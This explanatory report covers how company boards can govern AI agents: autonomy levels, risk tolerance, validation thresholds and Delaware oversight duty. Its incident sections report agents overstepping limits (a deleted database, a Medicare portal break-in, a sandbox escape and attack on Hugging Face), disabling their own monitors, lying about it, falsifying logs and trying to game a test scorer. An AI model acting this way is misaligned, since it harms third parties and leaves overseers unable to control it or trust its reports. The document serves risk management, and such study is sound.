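# Board governance of AI agents: risk registers and limits on action without human validation

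## What are AI agents, risk registers and risk tolerance?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software. Companies use agents to pay invoices, answer customers and change code, and many of these actions take effect before anyone has looked at them. Board governance of AI agents concerns how much of this a company's directors allow and how they check whether the company stays within those limits. Boards set spending limits for staff and kept lists of the company's risks long before agents existed, and much of the current guidance adapts those practices.

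Some of the fuller guidance comes from finance. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) as a consultation report on 10 June. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version followed on 15 October, with 12 voluntary practices and new material on agents.

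The final version also describes a large life insurer whose AI agents proved open to manipulation during testing. They tried to enter systems they had no authority to use, and one tried to delete data files. An agent can attempt a deletion only if somebody has given it an account or other tool for sending the command. Possibly nobody at the insurer had decided to give this agent that ability. Permissions are often bundled, so an engineer who grants one for a good reason may grant several others with it. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, gives the example of an agent with authority to book travel. Unless someone spells out the constraints, it may also have the technical access to approve expenses or reassign budgets.

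### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes a question and returns text. A person has to act on that text before it has any effect, which gives them some chance to catch errors. An agent acts without this check. Evans and colleagues observe that most AI systems companies now use respond to a prompt and stop when the task is complete, whereas an agent interprets an objective, plans several steps and carries them out through email, databases and other tools. It can also coordinate with other agents or create new ones. The underlying language model may be the same in both cases, so a customer-service chatbot becomes an agent when someone connects it to the refund system.

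*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) contrasts AI agents with the credit-scoring and pricing models that banks check through model risk management. A bank can record a credit scorecard's inputs, calculation and outputs when it registers the model. An agent chooses its tools while it runs, may take different steps for two identical requests, and may pass part of the work to other agents. The supplier can also change the underlying model while the bank changes nothing. Approving an agent at launch therefore means approving a range of possible actions, most of which nobody has listed. The Financial Stability Board adds that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make errors in any of them, and that the results may be difficult or impossible to reverse.

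### Human validation and the five autonomy levels

Human validation means a person's approval of a specific action before it takes effect. An action that takes effect without this approval is unvalidated, even if a person has approved the agent in general or approves the action afterwards.

Human oversight is a much broader term than human validation. The Financial Stability Board uses it to cover a "kill switch", which halts or constrains the system but does not undo what it has already done, and "contestability", which lets a customer appeal a decision such as the refusal of a loan. A company may well want both, but neither is a form of validation.

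Narayanan and Nagaraj assign each agent an autonomy level from 1 to 5, based on how far people govern what it does. The last column of the table below applies their scale to an agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

| Autonomy level | Name | What people do | When the agent pays an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-in-the-loop | Approve every action beforehand | The payment waits until a clerk releases it |
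| 2 | Human-on-the-loop | May intervene before a timeout ends | The payment leaves after 30 minutes unless a clerk blocks it |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Review the collected logs each day | The payment leaves at once; a clerk reads the day's list that evening |
| 4 | Asynchronous oversight | Look only at exceptions | The payment leaves at once; a clerk sees it only if a rule flags it |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Review no individual actions | The payment leaves at once and shows up only in the monthly totals |

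Only level 1 guarantees human validation. At level 2, a clerk can validate a payment by reviewing and approving it in time, but the payment goes through even if the clerk doesn't respond. Level 4 depends heavily on how well the escalation rules are written, because an error that no rule anticipates will pass as routine.

The names of the levels are less reliable than the numbers, because sources use the same name for different levels. Narayanan and Nagaraj use "human-on-the-loop" for the timeout arrangement at level 2. The Financial Stability Board uses it for human intervention "periodically or only where necessary", which matches level 4. Its example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries alone and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. A board that approves an agent because it is told there will be "a human on the loop" could be agreeing to either arrangement, so it should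 ask what happens when the human does nothing.

The scale is a proposal, and Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate their framework with a simulated inventory of 17 agents, not with experience in a working company. The scale's attraction for a board is that an auditor could check most of it, such as whether a clerk released a payment before it went out.

Narayanan and Nagaraj give each agent a single grade, but a company may reasonably want the same agent at level 4 for small refunds and at level 1 for large ones. In practice, this requires a validation threshold, the point above which an action needs human validation, measured by money, reversibility or something else. The Financial Stability Board similarly suggests human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions "above a certain value", and leaves each institution to set that value.

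### Boards, managers and the three lines of defence

Lipton, Cain and colleagues write in *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, a memorandum from the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, that boards "cannot and should not be involved in day-to-day risk management". Senior managers design and run the controls, and the board oversees their work. Delaware courts treat this oversight as a legal duty. Directors should know the company's principal risks and satisfy themselves that management's policies work as intended, and the minutes should show that they did so.

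Much of this happens in committees. The New York Stock Exchange leaves assessing and managing risk to the chief executive and senior managers, but requires a listed company's audit committee to discuss the policies that govern how they do it. A company may give the main job to a separate risk committee, as long as the audit committee still reviews the process in general terms. Reports about AI agents could plausibly go to either committee, so someone has to decide which one receives them.

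The word "board" also covers different bodies in different countries. In some it is a supervisory board with no executive functions, while in others it sets the general framework for managing the company. The Financial Stability Board accommodates these differences by assigning most duties to "the board and senior management" together, but this doesn't specify which of them sets a given limit.

Below the board, many companies organise risk management as three lines of defence. Business units are the first line. If the accounts department runs a payment agent, it owns the risk and must assess and control it. An independent risk function is the second line. It tracks AI risks across the company and challenges the department's assessment. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance, for instance by checking a sample of payments for the required approvals. The Financial Stability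 Board calls it essential that audit, risk management and testing stay separate from the team that developed the system, but accepts that the formality of the arrangement will vary with a company's size and complexity.

The chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for the security of the company's systems and data. For agents, this largely means managing credentials: which accounts an agent holds, what those accounts give access to, whether the logs show which agent did what, and how quickly someone can cut off an agent's access. The CISO would normally be responsible for two of the Financial Stability Board's recommendations, which are to give every agent an individual identifier and to apply "least privilege", the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task requires.

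The general counsel is the company's chief lawyer and is responsible for its legal position. This includes which laws and contracts apply to an agent's actions, whether the company must report an incident to a regulator, and the terms of contracts with AI suppliers. Evans and colleagues advise boards to check that these contracts contain audit rights, clear provisions on liability and an obligation to notify the company of changes. They also note that Australian law will usually hold a company responsible for what its AI systems do, even where no human gave an explicit instruction.

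Neither officer owns the payment agent. A CISO who signs off its permissions has judged only whether the access is secure, not whether the company should let software pay its suppliers at all. The CISO is not always an independent check either, because a CISO who runs the security systems is poorly placed to audit them. Both officers can review agents on fixed dates, but agents change between those dates. A trigger review is one that starts because of an event, such as a new tool, a model change or an incident.

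### Registers, appetite and tolerance

A risk register is the company's list of risks, each with its cause, likelihood, consequence, response and owner. An agent inventory lists the agents in use, with each one's owner, tools and permissions, but does not identify what could go wrong. The Financial Stability Board describes large banks that keep a central AI inventory in dedicated software, and others with less AI that use spreadsheets. Entries in the inventory and the register do not match one to one. Wrong payments are a single risk, to which two agents and a dozen clerks may all contribute, while one agent with access to both customer records and the bank account belongs under at least two risks.

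To decide how much risk is too much, a board needs two concepts besides the register, risk appetite and risk tolerance. People often use the terms interchangeably. Risk appetite is the total amount and kinds of risk a company is willing to take to meet its aims. Risk tolerance is the limit on one specific risk. A retailer with a large appetite for risk in opening new shops may still have almost no tolerance for losing customers' card details.

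The Financial Stability Board distinguishes risk appetite from risk tolerance in a footnote. Appetite is an aggregate that has to fit within the institution's "risk capacity", while tolerance covers the boundaries of specific risks that an institution "can take or withstand". That last phrase combines the loss a company would choose to accept with the loss it could survive, which is usually far larger. A board should keep the two separate and base its tolerance on the loss it would choose to accept, because a company that loses the most it can survive has nothing left to absorb a second accident.

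A risk tolerance can be a ban on certain actions rather than a sum of money. The Financial Stability Board's example of a boundary is a ban on fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. Evans and colleagues use the term "bright lines" for things an agent must never do independently, and suggest these might include actions affecting vulnerable people, as well as irreversible or high-value transactions above a defined threshold.

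Residual risk is the risk that remains after the company has applied its controls, and it is what the company should compare with its tolerance. If a payment agent's residual risk is too high, management can add a control, lower the agent's autonomy level or switch it off. Management can also ask the board for a higher tolerance, in which case the directors know what risk they are accepting.

Payments by human staff show how a tolerance becomes a rule. Suppose the board of a food wholesaler decides that no single fraud or error in payments should cost the company more than £100,000. That is too general for a clerk to apply, so the finance director sets specific limits. A clerk may release a payment of up to £10,000 alone, and anything larger needs a colleague's signature. No clerk may release more than £60,000 alone in one day. Staff check the bank statement each morning before new payments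 go out. A clerk who makes a mistake or acts dishonestly can therefore send out at most £60,000 before someone notices, unless a colleague colludes. The company's bank mandate includes the same limits, and the bank refuses any payment that breaks them.

The same quantities apply to an agent. The £10,000 limit is a validation threshold. Detection time runs from an agent's first harmful action until someone notices and stops the agent, which is one working day in the wholesaler's case. Exposure is the most an agent could lose or damage before someone stops it, here £60,000. There is also a reversibility window, the time the company has to undo an action, including its effects outside the company. For a bank transfer, this window may close as soon as the recipient moves the money on.

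Detection time is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the payment limits. If the wholesaler started checking its statement only once a week, it could lose £60,000 a day for five working days. The total of £300,000 would be three times the board's tolerance, even though the payment limits hadn't changed.

A clerk follows the rules partly because breaking them can get a clerk fired. With an agent, the limit has to be set where the agent cannot change it, such as in the bank's mandate or the permissions on its account. The Financial Stability Board suggests going further for payments, by restricting agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the transaction. A written instruction to the agent is a much weaker safeguard. The life insurer's test suggests that if people can manipulate agents into trying to access forbidden systems, the agents may not keep to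 a spending limit either.

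## What have agents done when no one checked?

In one of the earliest public cases, the only safeguard on the data was an instruction to ask first. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit that could run commands on the live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and then told him that a rollback could not restore it. Lemkin, who described the episode in public posts at the time, found the loss within about a day and recovered the data with a rollback.

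The lasting damage was small, partly by luck: the deletion could still be reversed, and Lemkin tried the rollback even though the agent had ruled it out. The requirement for human validation was written only in the agent's instructions, so it did not stop the database from carrying out the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not damage live data.

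### Agents that switched off their monitoring

Lemkin's agent broke a clear instruction, but two of OpenAI's internal coding agents may have read too much into one. AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) covers both cases, which OpenAI described in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent fixing a testing system switched off security alerts. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have counted the alerts as messages. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not.

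OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, so detection took 17 days at most. Neither agent had permission to weaken the monitoring, and OpenAI lost some of its ability to see what they were doing. A programmer was involved in the second case but did not approve the change beforehand, and got a false answer about it afterwards. AFP adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, and could not tell whether the two agents were overzealous or inclined to evade oversight.

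The two explanations have the same consequence for a company setting limits. Any estimate of exposure assumes that someone will detect a problem within a certain time. The food wholesaler described earlier can lose at most £60,000 because somebody reads the bank statement the next morning. If the payment agent could cancel the statement, the losses could go unnoticed for longer and exceed that figure.

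### The Medicare portal

An agent given a harmless task can still take dangerous actions. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without human approval. It retrieved public and non-public data and left a small test file on the server.

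OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

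The direct loss seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said much the same (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Much of the anger was about the delay in disclosure, which Albanese complained had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce.

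OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days between the breach and the email. Better monitoring could have helped it find the breach sooner, but the rest of the delay depended on somebody deciding to tell the Australians. Ordinary companies may also receive a warning about someone else's agent, and it may sit in an inbox that staff check once a day.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

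The largest and best-documented case involved Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent was allowed to attack a target program supplied with its task. It was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access, but it could install software through a shared internal service. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products to measure the models' full ability. Nobody approved individual actions, because the sandbox was meant to make that unnecessary.

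The agents got out of the sandbox through the shared service, which they used as a message board and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. It concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the scorer made no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

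The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, but it shut down the main model involved and delayed training runs.

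How long detection took depends on where the count starts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team saw such access and the message board |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
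| 7–8 July | Got back onto the internet | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

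Hugging Face needed about two days. OpenAI needed 11 days from the renewed internet access on 8 July, and 54 from the first unauthorised access in May. Even two days was slow for this attack, because the agents went from running code in one place to administrative control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report. A clerk who reads the agent's log every evening, as at autonomy level 3, might have discovered the attack only after most of the damage was done. A clerk who works Monday to Friday certainly would have, because the attack fell on a weekend.

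The June alert is more troubling than the slow detection because OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to the tests and the message board, but advised that the run need not stop. Those in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, even though an internal team had seen it in May. So OpenAI had the warning but no reliable way to get it to someone who would act on it.

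OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, writing in its reasoning that it should not do real harm. It waited, and another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The exchange resembles dual authorisation, but the second agent had no more authority than the first.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified some of the recorded actions. These falsifications looked like small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A company that relies on reviewing logs needs to keep them where its agents cannot change them.

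### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law and asks a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply has some support, since Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

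*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That is still an allegation, but the dates in OpenAI's own report support it. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The fact that other laboratories had the same problem doesn't really answer the allegation, which depends on what OpenAI's staff had seen by the end of June.

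### Agents under an outsider's control

In all these cases the agent went wrong without an attacker. The life insurer's tests suggest that an outsider might also take control of an agent. OpenAI found a related weakness at Hugging Face, where its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. Someone who can place a message where an agent will read it may be able to steer the agent in the same way.

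Anyone who controls an agent, including a thief, can use its permissions. A company that estimates an agent's exposure from its likely mistakes will get too low a figure, because a thief will look for the most valuable thing those permissions allow. Human validation does not help if the thief can also obtain the approval, for example by deceiving the clerk who gives it.

### How often agents cheat in tests

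Incidents show what can happen but not how often, and the rate of misconduct depends heavily on which agents are counted. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in, and that roughly 1,200 of them used the message board. Of the agents that used it and whose transcripts METR examined, at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions.

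A company can't predict how often an agent will cheat by multiplying a test rate by its own volume of work. A 1% cheating rate in tests of a model doesn't mean that an agent using it to handle 1,000 invoices a day will make ten bad payments. Safety tests tend to put agents in situations where cheating is possible and useful, and most invoices offer no such opportunity. A cheating rate also doesn't measure the size of a loss, because an agent that skips a tedious check and one that empties an account might each count as a single failure.

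A company's own rate could also be higher than the test rate. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent may behave well until it gets a job it cannot do. Companies assign such jobs by accident, for example by asking an agent to match an invoice to a purchase order that nobody raised.

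An agent's failure rate also depends on its permissions and safeguards. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Failure rates from a laboratory's tests are therefore a poor basis for predicting a company's losses. To estimate its own rate, a company has to test the agent with the tools, instructions and controls it will have in use. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, assuming the runs are independent.

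### Why agents do not fail independently

When a company runs several agents, their failures can be linked, as they were in the Hugging Face attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat.

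A made-up example shows how assuming that agents fail independently can understate the risk. Suppose the wholesaler runs ten payment agents, each with a 2% chance of misbehaving on a given day and each able to lose £60,000 before anyone notices. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more misbehave on the same day is about 1.6%. Now suppose that all ten can see one another's work, and that once one misbehaves, each of the others has a 50% chance of following, well below the share that joined the Hugging Face attack. The chance of two or more misbehaving rises to about 18%. On a day that starts with one bad agent, an average of 5.5 misbehave, with a possible loss of £330,000, compared with the board's tolerance of £100,000.

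At Hugging Face, the problem came partly from the number of agents and partly from their cooperation. The agents on the board divided up the work, shared what they found and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR thinks that together they achieved some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. A group of agents may therefore be able to do more than all its members could do working separately.

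Agents can also fail together without communicating. Ten agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, and a supplier's update changes all ten at once. If they use the same account, as many of OpenAI's test agents did, anyone who obtains its credentials can reach everything the group can. An inventory that lists each agent separately can easily omit these shared dependencies.

### Five types of scenario

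A risk register needs descriptions that will also fit next year's incidents. The cases above supply three of the five types below.

| Scenario type | What happens | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded authority | An agent does something that its task or instructions do not allow | Replit's deleted database; OpenAI's disabled monitors; the Medicare portal |
| Honest error at scale | An agent does a permitted thing wrongly, and repeats it before anyone notices | Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012, which involved conventional software and no AI agent |
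| Hijacking by an outsider | Someone else takes control of an agent and uses its permissions | No incident, but the life insurer's agents proved open to manipulation in testing |
| Spread between agents | One agent's misconduct or discoveries lead others to act | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Late disclosure | The company knows what its agent did but is slow to tell those affected | The Medicare portal |

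A single incident can belong to several types. The Medicare breach appears twice because the agent's conduct and the company's silence had different causes and need different owners. The Hugging Face incident also fits more than one type, because the agents exceeded their authority before they spread anything.

This table lists no real incident in which an AI agent was hijacked or made honest errors at scale. For honest errors, the gap probably reflects a lack of publicity more than a lack of risk. A break-in makes the news, while a company whose agent applies the wrong discount to 4,000 orders quietly corrects them and emails apologies. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't looked for. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by going back through billions of runs, and few companies that use agents do anything comparable, so an empty incident log may only mean that nobody has searched.

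## Why should the board set the limit?

Every company that runs an agent has a limit on what the agent can do, even if nobody chose it. When an engineer connects an agent to the payment system, the limit is whatever the agent's account allows. The argument for having the board set the limit instead is that letting an agent act unchecked means accepting some residual risk, and only the board sets the risk appetite for the whole company. The department that gains from the agent's speed does not bear the whole loss when something goes wrong. Several departments can also each set a reasonable limit and together expose the company to more risk than it can bear.

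There is some truth in all of this, but it supports a smaller role for the board than the argument suggests.

### Does every unchecked action carry a risk?

Any action an agent takes carries some risk, though often a very small one. Even a harmless-sounding task can go wrong, as when the OpenAI agent that was only supposed to be researching medical spending broke into the Medicare portal. But if an agent misnames some draft files, an employee can correct them in ten minutes, so not every risk deserves the board's time.

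Human validation carries risks too. Clerks approve bad invoices, and payments that wait for a clerk may arrive late. The Financial Stability Board points out that a financial institution without AI may be worse at catching fraud. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, warned in a letter of 30 April that companies that fail to embrace AI may be at a strategic disadvantage. It is therefore sensible to compare the residual risk with the agent to the residual risk with the clerks.

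The main difference between letting an agent pay unchecked and having a clerk approve each payment is that the company accepts the risk of all the agent's payments in advance, while the clerk can still refuse a strange one.

### Who gains and who pays?

Suppose the food wholesaler's accounts department wants a higher validation threshold for its payment agent. The change would save £30,000 a year in staff time but add a 10% yearly chance of an error costing £500,000. The department's budget would cover £100,000 of that, and the rest of the company would bear the remainder in legal fees, system repairs and lost customers. The department would therefore gain from the change, because its expected loss is only £10,000 a year. The company's expected loss is £50,000 a year, which exceeds the saving, even before considering the board's tolerance of £100,000.

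The Hugging Face break-in also caused harm beyond the team running the tests. Stopping the tests in June would have delayed that team somewhat. Continuing them led to the break-in at another company, delays to training runs elsewhere in OpenAI and a lawsuit against OpenAI. The published accounts put more weight on warnings that failed to reach the right people, and the outcome doesn't show that the team was careless because others would bear the consequences.

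Charging each department for the losses it causes corrects its incentive to set limits too high only when losses are small, because a department can't pay more than its budget and a manager can't lose much more than a job. If the CISO or the general counsel decides instead, that person has a reason to set limits too low, since either may be blamed for an incident and get little credit for the time an agent saves.

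Like the accounts department, the board won't bear all the damage an agent does, because some of it will fall on outsiders. Directors act for the company, so they have a financial reason to prevent that damage only to the extent that the company will have to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost business. Board limits therefore can't replace regulation.

### Can reasonable limits add up to an unreasonable one?

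Suppose the wholesaler's accounts, refunds and purchasing departments each run an agent and cap its exposure at £60,000. Each cap is within the board's tolerance of £100,000, but if all three agents fail in one incident, the company could lose £180,000.

When three departments each use an AI agent, their combined risk depends on how likely the agents are to fail together, as they might after a faulty update to a model that all three use. No single department can judge this, because it depends on what the other departments have bought.

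Permissions can also combine to create risks that can't be expressed as a sum of money. The purchasing agent might be able to update suppliers' bank details but not pay anyone, while the accounts agent might be able to pay any approved supplier but not change the details. Each arrangement is sensible by itself, but together they let a thief who deceives the purchasing agent receive payments from the accounts agent. Companies have long split these two jobs between employees for this reason, but the split gives little protection if the same forged email deceives both agents.

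Somebody has to look across the whole company, but it doesn't have to be the board. The independent risk function could do it, and a competent finance director could add up three exposures.

### What can the board do that managers cannot?

The board does not set risk appetite alone in every company. The Financial Stability Board gives the task to "the board and senior management" together, and in a firm run by its owner, the distinction between board and management may hardly exist.

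Chief executives often earn bonuses for growth or lower costs, which are the benefits companies expect from agents. If they also set the company's total limit, the accounts department's problem recurs at a higher level, with larger sums. Directors can turn down a chief executive's proposal, ask for another and ultimately replace the chief executive. This is a good reason for the board to approve the most the company may lose through its agents, but not for it to decide whether a clerk should check a £9,000 invoice.

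### Should the board leave the numbers to management?

Many directors would leave all the numbers to management. On this view, directors know too little about agents to choose well, the technology changes between board meetings, and a figure copied from management's slides gives only false comfort. The board should therefore approve principles and leave the rest to people who understand the systems.

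The case against having the board set the limit is partly right. APRA observed that many boards are still developing the technical literacy they need to challenge management on AI. Directors who meet every two months can't adjust a threshold each time a supplier changes its model, and regulators are not asking them to approve individual actions. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board put more weight on keeping overall accountability than on having a human in the loop.

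Most principles are too vague to forbid anything. A board that requires "appropriate human oversight" still allows all five autonomy levels, because a manager can call any of them appropriate. A principle constrains people only if it is specific enough for an auditor to find a breach, and for losses that usually means setting a number.

Directors don't need to know much about AI to set the numbers that matter most to a board. How much the wholesaler can afford to lose in one accident depends on its cash, its insurance and how lenient its bank is, which directors should already understand. The table divides the decisions on this basis, with invented answers for the wholesaler.

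| Decision | Who makes it | The wholesaler's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The largest acceptable loss from one incident | Board | £100,000, across all agents involved |
| Actions that always need human validation | Board | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| How far managers may loosen limits by themselves | Board | As far as they like while total exposure stays below £100,000 |
| Which events the board must hear about | Board | Any loss above £25,000, and any agent that gets around a control |
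| The validation threshold for payments | Finance director | £10,000 |
| The autonomy level of each agent | Department head, with a challenge from the risk function | Level 4 for small refunds, level 1 for large ones |
| The permissions on each account | CISO | The payment agent cannot edit supplier records |

Under this division, the board can choose a limit of £100,000 without technical help, but it can't easily tell whether management's estimate of the exposure is right. If the finance director reports £60,000 but has forgotten that two agents share an account, the directors will think they are within their limit when they are not. They need someone independent of the project to test the estimate, and enough understanding to recognise a poor answer. APRA expects directors to have that understanding, and mentions that some had relied too heavily on vendor presentations.

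### Delaware's duty of oversight

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what American directors risk personally if they neglect this duty. The duty is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after employees were accused of paying doctors for referrals. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit). Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to them.

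Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) describes two ways directors can breach the duty. They can fail to establish a reasonable reporting system, or they can have one and consciously fail to monitor it or respond to its warnings. In both cases shareholders must show bad faith. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win (*Duty of Oversight*, 2026). A successful claim has serious consequences, though, because Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

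For more than two decades, judges dismissed before trial most claims that a board had failed in its oversight duties. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, which the court called "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

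The first Boeing case followed in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Debevoise explains that the court let the claims proceed because it found that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular safety reports. The parties settled for $237.5 million. Boeing also set up an aerospace safety committee, put safety on the agenda of every board meeting and promised to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

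In 2023 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, extended the duty of oversight to officers in a case against McDonald's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information in their own areas and report serious warnings upwards, and it named the chief legal officer as an example. A general counsel who learns that an AI agent is breaking the law therefore can't safely keep quiet, and the same duty would probably apply to a CISO who is an officer of the company. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

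### The second Boeing case

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts to repair a defect, then failed to put them back or record the removal. Shareholders sued again. Reforms after the first case had created a reporting system for the board, so the shareholders could no longer argue that it lacked one. They argued instead that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings in the reports.

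Justice Morgan Zurn, who had also decided the first case, dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026. As Debevoise summarises the court's test, a report is a red flag only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It actually reaches the directors.
- It signals illegality or impending harm to the company so clearly that the need to act is evident.
- The directors consciously ignore it.
- It is closely connected to the harm that follows.

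The Boeing shareholders filled 95 pages with examples, but their claim failed the Caremark test for board oversight. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, note that some of the supposed warnings had nothing to do with the door panel, and that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality. The court worried that the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

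Directors breach this duty only if they act in bad faith, so a bad outcome alone is not a breach. Those who set up a reporting system, read what it produces and respond honestly are very unlikely to be liable, even if their response fails and a panel comes off an aircraft. Law firms that advise boards wrote most of the commentary on the ruling and have reason to welcome it, but their accounts of what the court held agree.

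Under these conditions, an alert about an agent can't count as a red flag if it never reached the directors, however alarming it looks afterwards. A security team might investigate an alert and let the agent continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June 2026, and nobody might tell the directors. The shareholders would then have to show that the directors made no good-faith effort to get such information in the first place, so a board with a poor but genuine reporting system would probably be safe.

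Some oversight claims survive a motion to dismiss. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) covers one that a judge allowed to proceed in September 2025. Trials remain extremely rare. A claim against Meta's directors reached trial in July 2025, perhaps the first involving a director of a public company, according to a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog. The parties settled on the second day. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described the directors as very likely to win, despite testimony that raised doubts about how warnings reached them.

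### Has a court applied the duty to AI agents?

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about any kind of AI risk by 14 May 2026. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is a different kind of case because the state is suing the company, whereas in an oversight claim shareholders sue the company's directors.

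The closest precedent may be a cybersecurity case brought by shareholders of the software company SolarWinds. Hackers had broken into the company and used its product to reach its customers. The shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. The Court of Chancery dismissed their claim in 2022. It criticised the board's reporting but did not find bad faith, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law.

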